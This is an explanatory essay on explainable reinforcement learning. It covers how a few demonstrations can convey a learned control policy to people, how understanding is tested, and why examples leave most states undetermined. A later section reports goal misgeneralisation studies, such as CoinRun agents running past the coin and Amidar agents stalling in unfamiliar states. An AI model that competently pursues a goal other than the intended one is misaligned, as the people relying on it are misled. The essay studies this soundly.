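# Showing people how a learned control policy behaves, and what a few demonstrations leave out

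## What does it mean to communicate a policy to a person?

A control policy is the part of a machine that takes in a description of the current situation and returns an action, such as steering two degrees left, closing the gripper or picking up a parcel. Engineers used to write most policies by hand. Many are now produced by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more of them. The resulting policy is usually a neural network. People who ride in such a machine, work beside it or have to approve it need some idea of how it will behave, and an obvious way to give them one is to let them watch a few runs. The field of explainable reinforcement learning studies this and other ways of making learned policies understandable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers.

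### A delivery robot on a grid

Take a robot that carries a parcel across a floor of 10 by 10 squares. It has six actions: up, down, left, right, pick up and drop. The parcel always starts on the same square and always goes to the same destination, a few squares are muddy, and dropping works only at the destination. (Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught people the policy of a very similar robot on a grid of 4 by 3.)

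A *state* is everything the robot's choice may depend on. Here it consists of the robot's square and whether it is carrying the parcel, which gives 200 states. A *policy* assigns an action to every state or, if it is partly random, a probability to every action in each state. A *trajectory*, or run, is the alternating sequence of states and actions that the policy produces from a starting square until delivery. A *demonstration* is a trajectory shown to a person to teach them how the robot behaves.

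The *reward function* supplies the scores. Suppose every action costs 1 point, entering a muddy square costs another 3, and a delivery earns 20. The *action value*, written Q(s,a), is the expected total score if the robot takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Most definitions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which this example ignores. Suppose the loaded robot is on the bottom row, three squares to the left of its destination, with mud on the square to its right. Going straight takes three moves and one drop and crosses one muddy square, so Q(s, right) = 20 − 4 − 3 = 13. Going around the mud takes two more moves, so Q(s, up) = 20 − 6 = 14. A policy that picks the action with the highest value therefore moves the robot up.

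This robot's whole policy can be shown on a single sheet, without choosing examples. The sheet has two copies of the grid, one for when the robot is empty and one for when it is loaded, with the action written in each square.

A policy can't be written out as a finite list of states and actions when the states vary continuously. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, trained networks to drive a simulated car on a highway. The state consists of the car's lane, position and heading, plus the relative positions, headings and speeds of the cars around it. All of these except the lane vary continuously. The action is any number between −1 and 1, and it changes the steering angle. Rounding the numbers would make such a list finite, but it could still be far too long for a person to check. A robot arm with seven joints, each rounded to one of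 100 angles, has 10¹⁴ poses, and someone who checked one pose a second would need about three million years. That count leaves out how fast the joints move and what the gripper holds.

### Why people show runs instead of the policy itself

A policy in the right form can be readable even if it covers an enormous number of states. The rule "If loaded, and the next square towards the destination is dry, go there" covers most of the delivery floor, and would cover most of a floor a thousand times larger. Each rule states its conditions, so a reader can take any state, find the rule that applies and get the action. Saulières classes lists of rules, decision trees, equations and short programs as inherently understandable policies, and contrasts them with methods that train a readable model to imitate an opaque policy.

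A neural network has no such form. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) uses a small network that takes in 25 numbers about the road, passes them through two layers of 256 units each, and returns values for five actions such as "lane left" and "slower". Those layer sizes imply about 76,000 weights. The owner can print every weight, but none belongs to overtaking or braking the way a rule does, because the action in any one state depends on thousands of weights together, and the same weights help determine the action in most other states. The straightforward way to find out what the network does in a given state is to feed it that state and see which action results.

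Any policy that can act can produce a run by choosing one action after another. People can watch runs without access to the policy's weights or any knowledge of mathematics. The obvious substitutes, such as reward numbers and safety records, have their own problems. Narayan cites earlier work in which people found the bare reward numbers of a complex policy overwhelming. Huang and colleagues point out that a passenger who hears that a car has driven a million miles without an accident still can't tell which situations it can't handle.

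### The policy-summary problem

If people can watch only a little, somebody has to choose what they watch. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, in *Summarizing agent strategies*, proposed a conceptual framework for this task, and Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, wrote it as an optimisation problem:

maximise ρ( π̂(T, M), π ) over all sets T of k state–action pairs

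Here π is the real policy and T is the *policy summary*, a set of k states together with the action that the policy takes in each. M is a model of how the viewer reasons from examples. Given T, M outputs π̂, the policy that the viewer now believes the machine has. The function ρ measures how similar the believed policy is to the real one. The best summary is therefore the set of k examples that brings the viewer's guess about the whole policy closest to the real one. Most people would rather watch a clip than read isolated states, so other researchers, including Septon and colleagues, let T consist of k trajectories of l steps each.

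Most of the difficulty with the formula lies in specifying M and ρ, and nobody knows M. A viewer might copy the action from the most similar state they remember, or might infer the robot's goal and reason from there. A set of examples that works well for one of these approaches can work poorly for the other.

Lage and colleagues used two versions of ρ. One is the share of states outside the summary in which the believed policy picks the same action as the real one. The other is the difference between the total rewards the two policies would collect. A viewer can do well on one and badly on the other. Someone who thinks the delivery robot goes up and then right, when it goes right and then up, gets individual actions wrong but the total reward exactly right. In one of the paper's simulations, a reconstructed HIV treatment policy predicted actions badly but came close to the original in value.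 Which version matters depends on why the viewer needs to understand the policy; someone who has to walk across the robot's floor, for example, needs to know its path.

The value of ρ also depends on which states it averages over. On their grid, Lage and colleagues tested every state that the summary had left out. The HIV simulator has continuous states, so there they tested the states that came up in five episodes of 200 steps. This is reasonable, but it changes what ρ measures from "close to the real policy everywhere" to "close in the states the policy happened to visit". Continuous actions are a separate problem. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) notes that the earlier summary methods it reviews all relied on a discrete set of actions to decide which trajectories to show.

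### Unshown states, unfamiliar states and coverage

A situation can be new to the person watching a machine, to the policy controlling it, or to both, and these cases are easy to confuse. A state is *unshown* if the viewer has not seen the policy act in it, and *unfamiliar* if it is unlike those in the policy's training.

Most unshown states are familiar from training. The delivery robot may have crossed a certain square fifty thousand times in training without the viewer ever seeing it there. Training will at least have pushed the policy towards sensible actions in such a state, so a viewer who assumes competence will often guess right. If mud is spilled in a pattern that never came up in training, the state is both unshown and unfamiliar, and neither the demonstrations nor the training gives direct evidence of what the policy will do. Viewers are shown an unfamiliar state only if someone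 deliberately sets up a strange situation and films it.

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) divides states in a related way, by which ones an agent can reach. On-policy states are those the agent meets when it follows its own policy from its usual starts. Off-policy states are those it doesn't meet but some other policy would. Unreachable states are valid under the rules of the environment, but no policy can reach them from the permitted starts. In the paper's example, an agent must move one column to the right at every step, so it can never visit the upper left corner of its grid, though it could still get to the goal if someone placed it there.

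Off-policy and unreachable states aren't necessarily unfamiliar to the agent. It may have visited off-policy states while exploring during training, and an outside evaluator often can't tell whether it did. Unreachable states never occurred in training, but some differ from ordinary states in only one detail. Whether that detail makes them unlike the training states depends on what the network treats as similar, which is hard to know beforehand.

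*Coverage* is the share of the states a policy may meet in use for which the demonstrations determine what it will do. Five runs of 20 steps pass through at most 100 of the delivery robot's 200 states, so coverage is at most one half for a viewer who assumes nothing. Even that requires a policy without randomness, since a single run of a random policy shows only one draw from its probabilities. For the simulated car, any finite number of runs gives zero coverage. All further coverage comes from assumptions that tie unshown states to shown ones, such as that similar states get similar actions or that the robot pursues one fixed goal. Counting the policies that fit the same runs shows how much the viewer has to rely on those assumptions. Coverage also depends on how states are weighted. If they are weighted by how often they occur, clips of an empty road cover most of a car's driving but very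 few of the dangerous situations it meets.

### Testing whether the viewer has understood

A viewer's understanding of a policy, which researchers call a mental model, is no easier to inspect than the policy in the network. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) scored the mental models of 124 people after showing them an agent in a simple strategy game. Most studies set viewers a task and mark their answers, but the tasks differ considerably in what a correct answer proves about the viewer's understanding.

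**Predicting the next action** comes closest to the formal problem. Lage and colleagues showed people a summary on one side of the screen and asked them to predict nine actions in states it left out. Guessing would have scored 25% in the HIV simulator and 20% on the grid. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, list the strengths and weaknesses of such measures. Predictions of the next action are easy to verify, but viewers can sometimes guess the answer, and one action out of hundreds reveals little about where a run is heading. When the action is continuous, such as a steering angle, the experimenter has to choose which options to offer, and a lenient choice makes the question easy.

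Narayan had people draw the robot's entire path through a new layout and scored it both as right or wrong and by *regret*, the reward lost relative to the best path. In the example above, a viewer who sends the robot straight through the mud has a regret of 14 − 13 = 1. If mud took away 10 points, the same mistake would have a regret of 8. Narayan also repeated the test 24 to 36 hours later. Few such studies do this, but it seems worth doing if the viewer will work with the robot the next day.

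**Predicting success** is coarser. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) asked 20 people which robots could complete which tasks. This may be all a supervisor needs, but a person can correctly predict whether a robot will arrive without knowing which way it will go.

**Picking the better of two policies** is a suitable test for someone deciding which one to buy. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, found that people judged agents' capabilities more successfully from the important moments their algorithm selected than from baseline summaries. Guessing gets half of such comparisons right on average, so the test needs many answers. The summaries must also differ where the policies differ. According to *I Don't Think So* (2021), two agents of very unequal ability may look much the same when an algorithm summarises each one separately. "Better" can also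 be ambiguous, so Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, had people choose the agent that fitted a specified goal.

**Deciding when to take control** is the test with the most obvious practical stakes, because a person can take over unnecessarily or fail to take over before a crash. Huang and colleagues showed people traffic situations and asked how likely they would be to take over from the policy in each.

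**Naming the goal** concerns the agent's behaviour over a whole run. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. They gave 100 people an explanation of an agent's behaviour and the list of four goals. People named the right goal 53.0% of the time with a clip of the agent in a similar moment from its training, 34.9% with a forecast of its coming rewards, 28.7% with its next action described in words, and 22.5% with an image that highlighted what influenced that action. Guessing gives 25%. A correct goal is a compact piece of knowledge that applies in every state where the agent pursues it competently. However, choosing from four options is far easier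 than naming a goal unprompted, and a person can know that the robot delivers parcels but be wrong about how it deals with the mud.

All of these scores can reflect what people already knew. For example, people can predict that a car will stay on the road without watching the policy drive. For this reason, Narayan replaced mud with plain yellow squares, and Lage and colleagues disguised the names of the disease and the drugs. Gyevnar and Towers recommend adding a group that gets no explanation. A high score on states from the policy's ordinary runs is also no evidence that people would score well on unfamiliar states.

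### Why satisfaction and trust ratings are weaker evidence

Asking people whether they understood is much easier than testing them. Gyevnar and Towers object that the answers measure opinion and vary with the wording of the question and who is answering. They want to measure whether an explanation changes what people can do. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), which tested explanations of Social Security choices rather than of a robot, found that people reported satisfaction with explanations that had no useful content, and that satisfaction correlated only weakly with test scores.

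The same gap appears with learned policies. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people rated their understanding of the clips at 3.56 out of 5 and of the next-action descriptions at 3.50, but their accuracy was 53.0% with the clips and 28.7% with the descriptions. Huang and colleagues compared a better and a worse driving network. People who had watched the moments in which the choice of action mattered most tended to rate the better network as more trustworthy, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their decisions about taking control did distinguish between the two networks.

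Gyevnar and Towers would keep the ratings alongside the tests. Ratings give some indication of whether people will adopt a method. They also let researchers check whether more confident viewers are more accurate, which matters because a viewer who is sure and wrong may be worse off than one who saw nothing. For the Ms. Pac-Man clips, accuracy roughly rose with confidence, from 31% among "unconfident" answers to only 60% among "very confident" ones.

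## Why do a few examples leave the rest of a policy open?

A learned policy produces a definite action even in states that nobody has demonstrated, although people sometimes call it "undefined" there. Once training ends, the network's weights stay fixed, and the network computes an action for any input of the right size, even a list of random numbers. But the demonstrations may not determine the action in an undemonstrated state, because many policies that act differently there would have produced the same runs. The training data may not determine it either. A second network, trained on the same states from different random starting weights, could match the original throughout training and still act differently in that state. A viewer who has only the runs therefore has to predict what the network will do.

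### Counting the policies that fit

To keep the numbers small, suppose the delivery robot can only move up, down, left or right, and consider only the policies for when it is carrying a parcel. With 100 squares and 4 moves, there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. If a few runs together pass through 30 different squares, the viewer can rule out every policy that disagrees with any of those 30 moves, which leaves 4⁷⁰, about 1.4 × 10⁴².

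Only about one policy in 10¹⁸ is consistent with what the viewer has seen. But on any square the viewer hasn't seen, a quarter of these remaining policies move up, a quarter down, a quarter left and a quarter right. A viewer who considered them all equally likely would predict that move no better than someone who had watched nothing.

Most of those policies send the robot in circles or into a wall, and a viewer will assume that a working robot does neither. Suppose the viewer also assumes that there is no mud, that the destination is the top right corner, and that the robot always takes a shortest route. In the 18 other squares of the destination's row and column, only one move shortens the route, so the viewer knows the robot's move there without seeing it. In each of the remaining 81 squares, going up and going right are equally good. That leaves 2⁸¹ shortest-route policies, about 2.4 ×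 10²⁴, before the viewer has watched anything. In any of these 81 squares that the demonstrations don't show, assuming competence improves the viewer's odds of guessing the move from one in four to one in two. To do better, the viewer has to assume something about how the robot chooses between equally good moves.

### The fewest examples that can settle a policy

*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) examines how much a better choice of examples can help. A teacher knows a rule that sorts cases into yes and no, and wants a learner to identify it exactly from examples. The rule comes from a known class of rules. A set of examples succeeds only if exactly one rule in the class fits all of them, so that any learner who chooses a rule consistent with the examples ends up with the right one. (This condition stops the teacher and learner from cheating with a code in which,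 say, the choice of the first example reveals which rule it is.) The *teaching dimension* of the class is the number of examples needed to teach its hardest rule when the teacher chooses them as well as possible.

The definition also applies to policies with four actions instead of two answers. If the class contains every policy on 100 squares, its teaching dimension is 100, because the teacher has to show the action for every square. If the teacher leaves out any square, another policy that differs from the real one only in that square also fits the examples.

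A viewer who already knows what kind of rule the policy follows can need far fewer examples. Suppose the robot slows down inside one zone, and the viewer knows that the zone is a rectangle. Six squares are then enough to identify the zone, however large the floor is. Two are opposite corners of the zone, where the robot slows down, and the other four are the two squares just outside each of those corners, where it doesn't. Goldman and Kearns show that a box in d dimensions needs 2 + 2d examples. They also consider a simple kind of decision list, a chain of the form "if this feature is present, answer yes; otherwise, if that one is present, answer no". With n features, 2n − 1 examples are always enough. A list over 20 features therefore needs at most 39 examples, although the features can combine in about a million ways.

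Even a small class of policies can take many examples to teach. Suppose there are 101 candidate policies, one that acts properly in every square and 100 that each make a mistake in a different square. If the robot has a fault, one example in the faulty square identifies its policy. If it has none, the viewer must see all 100 squares, because each example rules out only one possible fault. Goldman and Kearns use this construction to show how high the teaching dimension can be, and they prove that removing the faultless rule from the class reduces it to one. But a person who has to approve a machine usually wants to establish that it is faultless. Their analysis of rules built from several alternatives has a similar limit. A teacher can force the learner to add an alternative, but no example can show that there are no more, so the learner has to know the number of alternatives beforehand.

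These results also require the teacher to know which class the learner has in mind. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Teaching a black-box learner* that the teacher generally doesn't know this when the learner is human. For the rule "brake if the gap to the next car is below 20 metres", two examples close to the cut-off, one on either side, are enough to teach a viewer who is thinking about gaps. Another viewer may be looking for a cut-off in speed, and a third for one in the other car's size. Dasgupta and colleagues construct a case with k such features and 2k situations, where two examples would teach any one of these viewers but only the full set of 2k would teach them all. A teacher who can quiz the learner between examples can often manage with far fewer examples. However, the quizzes get very long, and the researchers consider their procedure better suited to teaching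 machines than people.

### How much smoothness helps

For a steering policy, the natural assumption is that similar states get similar actions. A *Lipschitz constant*, written L, makes this precise: the action changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two states. Scale each of the d numbers that describe a state so that it runs from 0 to 1, and let the distance between two states be the largest difference in any one of those numbers. A viewer who sees the action in one state then knows it to within ε in every state no further than ε/L away. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) takes the same step to count how many points an optimiser must test. Each example covers a small cube with sides of 2ε/L, and filling the whole state space takes about

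(L / 2ε)^d

examples. Let steering run from −1 to 1, with L = 5 and ε = 0.1, so that L/2ε is 25. Two numbers per state require 25² = 625 examples. Six numbers require 25⁶, about 244 million, and a person who watched one example a second would need almost eight years. Huang and colleagues' simulated car reaches six numbers with only one other car on the road.

A viewer couldn't get the same guarantee from fewer examples by reasoning better. Krieg and Ullrich (2026) explain why in *Approximation of Functions*, a survey of what finitely many samples can determine. Suppose that every example shows the car with its wheel straight. One policy that fits steers right by L times the distance to the nearest example, and another steers left by the same amount. They agree on all the examples, so no method of inference can tell them apart. With L = 5, the steering at a state only 0.2 away from the nearest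 example might be anything from full left to full right.

Krieg and Ullrich call such a function a *fooling function*. They also show that the possible error is largest when every sample is zero, which means that uneventful driving is the least informative kind to watch. A sharp change is much more informative. If the steering goes from −1 to 1 between two states 0.4 apart, the policy must change at the maximum rate, L = 5, all the way from one to the other, so the viewer knows every action on the straight line between them.

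Assuming that the policy is smoother usually still leaves the viewer needing too many examples. Krieg and Ullrich report that an approximation with a guarantee everywhere needs at least 2⁵⁰ samples in 100 dimensions, even for functions whose derivatives of every order stay between −1 and 1. They find structural assumptions more useful, such as that the function is a sum of pieces that each depend on only a few inputs. If the steering angle were a sum of six contributions, one for each number in the state, the viewer would need about 900 examples instead of 244 million. (Each contribution must be known to within a sixth of 0.1, which takes 150 examples.) But each example would have to change one number and hold the other five still, which never happens in traffic, and the viewer would have to know that the steering angle is such a sum.

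A viewer who assumes that a policy acts alike in similar states can need many examples, even on a small grid. In simulations on a grid of 81 squares, Lage and colleagues tested summaries of 12 to 60 states on a model viewer that copied actions from similar states. Its predictions improved with every increase in size, so more examples still helped even after a summary of 48 squares.

### When the constant is large or unknown

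Using the formula requires knowing L, which is usually unknown for a neural network. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for networks with two layers, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Researchers use bounds instead. Multiplying the most that each layer can stretch its input gives an upper bound, and the steepest slope found among sampled inputs gives a lower bound.

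Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found that the upper and lower bounds on the steepest slope of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, differ by about 40 orders of magnitude. They argue that the lower bound is much closer to the truth, and their evidence is fairly good: in a related network, blending the training images where the slopes were steepest raised the slopes by less than a factor of two. However, a guarantee requires an upper bound, and slopes at and between training images are weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

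Even a tiny network can be steep. Khromov and Singh trained one to sort points in a plane into three groups, sampled a million points and estimated its Lipschitz constant at about 144. If each state has two numbers, a steering policy that steep would need 518,400 examples instead of 625. With six numbers per state, it would need more than 10¹⁷. Training tends to make a network steeper. In another of their small networks, the lower bound on the constant grew 63-fold between the first and last epochs. All of these networks were classifiers, which have to change their answer abruptly at the border between two groups, so a steering network may well be gentler, but a viewer can't tell from a few runs.

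Some good policies shouldn't be smooth. A car heading for an obstacle should swerve left if it is slightly left of the obstacle's centre, and right if slightly right. A policy with a small L would have to steer straight ahead at the obstacle somewhere in between. Policies that choose from a short list of actions, such as "lane left" and "slower", also jump whenever the choice changes. For all these policies, the viewer needs to know where the jumps are. Two examples can locate a cut-off on a line, but not a whole border in more than one dimension.

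### Why runs are worse than scattered examples

The figure of 625 is for evenly spaced examples. Under the smoothness assumption, the error that a viewer can rule out everywhere depends on the state furthest from any example or, as Krieg and Ullrich explain, on the largest hole in the sample. A set of runs tends to leave very large holes.

The delivery robot is an extreme case. Its parcel always starts on the same square and its policy has no randomness, so every run repeats the first exactly. Varying the starting square helps less than one might expect, because on a floor where nothing else moves, runs of such a policy can merge but never split. Once the loaded robot enters a square that it crossed in an earlier loaded run, it repeats that run to the end. Suppose it always goes up to the top row and then right to the corner. A run from the bottom left shows 19 squares. A run from any other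 square in the bottom row adds 9 new ones, then repeats squares already shown. Ten starts, one at the bottom of each column, would cover the entire floor, but one would have to know the policy already to know that these are the right ten.

With continuous states, the runs rarely coincide exactly, but they bunch together. Consecutive moments of a drive are nearly the same state, so a thousand steps show far less than a thousand separate examples would. Even if every step landed in a different cube, they would reach at most 1,000 of the 244 million cubes. A good driving policy visits a narrower range of states than a clumsy one because it corrects every drift while it is still small. The car stays near the middle of its lane, so the viewer never sees how the policy steers from the hard shoulder.

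A few example runs show the viewer roughly what they need, in roughly the right proportions, if the machine stays in the same narrow set of states in use. What the runs leave out matters when a gust of wind, another driver or a worn tyre pushes the machine off its usual path, which is also when a person most needs to know what it will do.

### How prediction errors compound

A viewer who predicts single actions well can still be poor at predicting a whole run. If the viewer is right 95% of the time at each step and the errors are independent, the chance of predicting all 50 steps of a run correctly is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The viewer would need 98.6% accuracy per step to have a 50% chance of predicting the whole run correctly, and 99.9% to have a 95% chance.

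Real errors probably aren't independent. Someone with a single false belief about mud will be right on every dry route and wrong on the muddy ones. If all of the errors fell in one run out of twenty, only 5% of runs would contain any. Two people with the same score on single actions can therefore differ greatly in how well they predict whole runs, so it's worth testing predictions of both actions and runs.

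This arithmetic assumes that the viewer sees the robot's true position before each prediction. Narayan's participants drew whole paths without that help. One wrong turn puts the imagined robot on a square that the real one would not have visited, and the viewer must then predict a move from there that the runs may never have shown.

Roboticists know this problem in reverse, when a machine learns from human demonstrations. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that a learner that makes one mistake may meet observations completely unlike the expert's, and then make more mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) quantifies this effect. If the learner errs with probability ε in each state and a run lasts H steps, the loss in total reward can grow as εH², up to about H when each step is worth at most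 one point. The square arises because the learner has H chances to make its first mistake, and each mistake can spoil all the remaining steps. With ε = 0.001 and H = 50, the average loss would be 0.05 points if each error spoiled only its own step, but compounding can raise it to around 2.5 points.

The usual remedy is DAgger, short for data aggregation. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, the learner acts, an expert supplies the correct action in the states the learner reached, and the learner trains again with those examples added. A human viewer could do the equivalent by predicting a path and then watching what the policy does where the prediction strayed. This seems a sensible way to use a small number of examples, but it has no general guarantee. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without further assumptions, no learner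 can beat the H² growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert. The proof relies on an environment designed to make mistakes harmful, and mistakes do less harm on most floors and roads.

### Which assumptions could be justified?

Examples determine a policy only when combined with assumptions about it, so a person can learn from a few runs only if they hold such an assumption and it is true of the policy. Engineers can make some assumptions true by design, for example by limiting L during training or by building the policy as a short decision list, and then tell the viewer what they did. A viewer could also assume that the robot pursues one goal and infer that goal from its runs. This could let the viewer predict behavior in many more states than similarity does, because a goal affects what the robot does even in states that look nothing like the ones shown.

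An ordinary high-capacity network has no such design limit. It could have fitted almost any assignment of actions to its training states, so its architecture alone doesn't justify assuming that its policy is smooth, follows a short list of rules or has a stable goal. Training may still produce these regularities, and it often seems to in familiar states. Experiments on trained networks are needed to find out whether they persist in unfamiliar ones.

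## Do trained networks really behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar states?

Trained networks do behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar states, sometimes while looking entirely competent. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether agents can play levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on as many as they like. Agents trained for long enough on enough levels learned to play almost perfectly on all CoinRun levels. Someone who watched such an agent play a few levels could correctly expect it to do equally well on the next.

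### An agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 game levels in which a coin always lay beside the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin lay in a random reachable place. The agents still got past the obstacles to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin on the way. In training, going to the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward.

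This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in an unfamiliar situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, since otherwise the failure is one of ability. The paper uses "goal" to mean only a task that fits the agent's behaviour, without assuming that the network represents the goal or desires to reach it.

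More demonstrations from the training levels would not have helped. Someone who watched the agent play all 100,000 levels would have seen it repeatedly collect the coin, but would have had no evidence of what it would do if the coin were somewhere else.

Clips from the changed levels can mislead too. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 changed levels. A crude program that only ever moved right, jumping or ducking at random, got it in 55.50% of levels because the coin often lies in the way, so the agent's success rate is weak evidence that it seeks the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think its small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level they found the agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it. One clip like that is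 more useful to a viewer than many in which the agent happens to pick up the coin.

The agent's behaviour fitted the goal "go right", but it also fitted the goal of reaching the wall. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The *critic*, a part of the network that estimates future reward during training, had learned something different. Its estimates were highest just before the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. Using a network's own estimates to choose demonstrations is therefore risky, because the estimates can be wrong in the same unfamiliar states as the policy, and in a different way.

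### When the agent simply stops working

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that failed in both ways. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following and collecting penalties, although its observations included the penalties. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Getting stuck was the milder failure, because an agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1, while the agent following the wrong partner scored well below zero.

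Witty and colleagues mostly found agents that stopped working. They used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns points by travelling along the line segments of a board while avoiding five enemies. They built their own version so they could change one detail at a time. In their main example, they filled in one segment before the game began, as if the player had already travelled along it. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell roughly tenfold.

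They then ran broader tests. In some, the agent took over partway through a game, after a human, another agent or a burst of random moves had led to a state it wouldn't normally reach. In others, the game began from a board that could never occur in training, for example with an enemy missing or an extra segment. The agent did worst when they filled in one to four segments or started the player on a random tile. It mostly stood still, and many games ended before it had travelled along a single segment. These boards weren't much harder to play, since agents trained directly on them reached 77% of the normal score with filled segments and 90% with random starting tiles.

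Witty and colleagues also measured how unfamiliar each state was to the network by comparing its last-layer activity with that seen during training. The less familiar a state was by this measure, the worse the agent played. The network consistently overestimated how much reward it would collect from states that its own policy would not have reached, so its estimates did not signal the poor play.

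However, these agents had unusually narrow training. Every game started from the same position, and the enemies moved on a fixed timetable. When Witty and colleagues began each training game with 50 random moves, the agent earned almost twice as much reward on the altered boards. Training longer on the usual games made it slightly worse on the altered boards.

### Equal scores, different networks

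The CoinRun agents made the same mistake regardless of the random seed used in training. Someone who knew where the coins had been in training could have suspected the mistake. Other failures differ between networks, even when the training data and procedure are the same.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for such differences in networks for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They retrained networks while changing only arbitrary details, such as the random seed, and kept those that scored equally well on new data of the familiar kind. They then gave these networks *stress tests*, inputs designed to check one aspect of a network's behaviour, and the results diverged. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if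 it can return many networks that perform equally well on familiar data. The choice among those networks is arbitrary if nothing in the procedure favours one over another.

They contrast this with cases in which the training data push every good network towards the same mistake. For example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Every accurate network would tend to use these marks, because they predict the diagnosis in the data.

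The study covered networks that classify and predict, so it is only indirect evidence about control policies. But if control policies behave similarly, a person who has learned how one robot behaves may be wrong about its replacement, even if the manufacturer trained both in the same way and they complete the same number of tasks. Someone would have to test the particular network in the replacement, because knowing how it was trained wouldn't be enough to tell how it behaves.

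### What the training history predicts

If mistakes like the one in CoinRun follow from the training, someone who knows the training should be able to predict them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far this is possible. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes and were rewarded for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and another 96 had a second stage of training, usually on a different object. For part of the study, they added 190 agents whose mazes also contained a second object that gave no reward, for a total of 298.

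They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. The objects came in four colours and six shapes, including one colour and two shapes that no training goal had. That gave 24 objects and 276 pairs, and each agent made 100 runs with each pair.

The agents' choices were fairly orderly, even though training had set no goal for most of these pairs. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess player's rating. They based the scores on three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest, leaving out near-ties. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the tested pairs, so a list of 24 scores can replace most of a table of 276 comparisons. This is good evidence against the idea that networks behave arbitrarily outside their training.

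The scores also depended on the training in regular ways. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. A preference from the first stage often survived the second. For example, an agent that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross kept strong preferences for blue things and diamonds. But if the two training objects shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and the feature introduced in the second stage less. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross learned to value red, and valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained on the red cross alone.

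Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call *latent policy gradients*, which simulates how an agent's preferences change during training. In a simplified version, the value of an object is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and everything starts at zero. Training on an object raises both of its features equally until the object's value reaches a target, say 2. The two agents then turn out as follows:

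| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the red cross already has a value of 1 when the second stage begins, because red does. The remaining 1 is split between red and cross, so the agent learns little about crosses. Both agents that trained on red crosses end up valuing them at 2, so a viewer watching them fetch red crosses would see no difference. When the choice is between a red ring and a blue cross, the agent that trained only on the red cross values both at 1, while the other values the ring at 1.5 and the cross at 0.5. In the model, the odds of choosing one object over another are e raised to the difference in value, so this second agent favours the ring by about 2.7 to 1.

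The full model allows some features to have more influence than others, and training on one feature to affect the value of another. It has 57 adjustable numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents. Given only an agent's training history, it correctly predicted 87.71% of clear preferences when Brown and Young counted every run, and 79.03% when they left out the runs that ended at neither object. These figures are for the agents used to fit the model, but its error was only about 1% higher on other agents. A version given only the last stage of training got 77.28% instead of 87.71%, so the earlier stage matters. A version that ignored the order of the stages got 87.10%, so the order mattered less overall.

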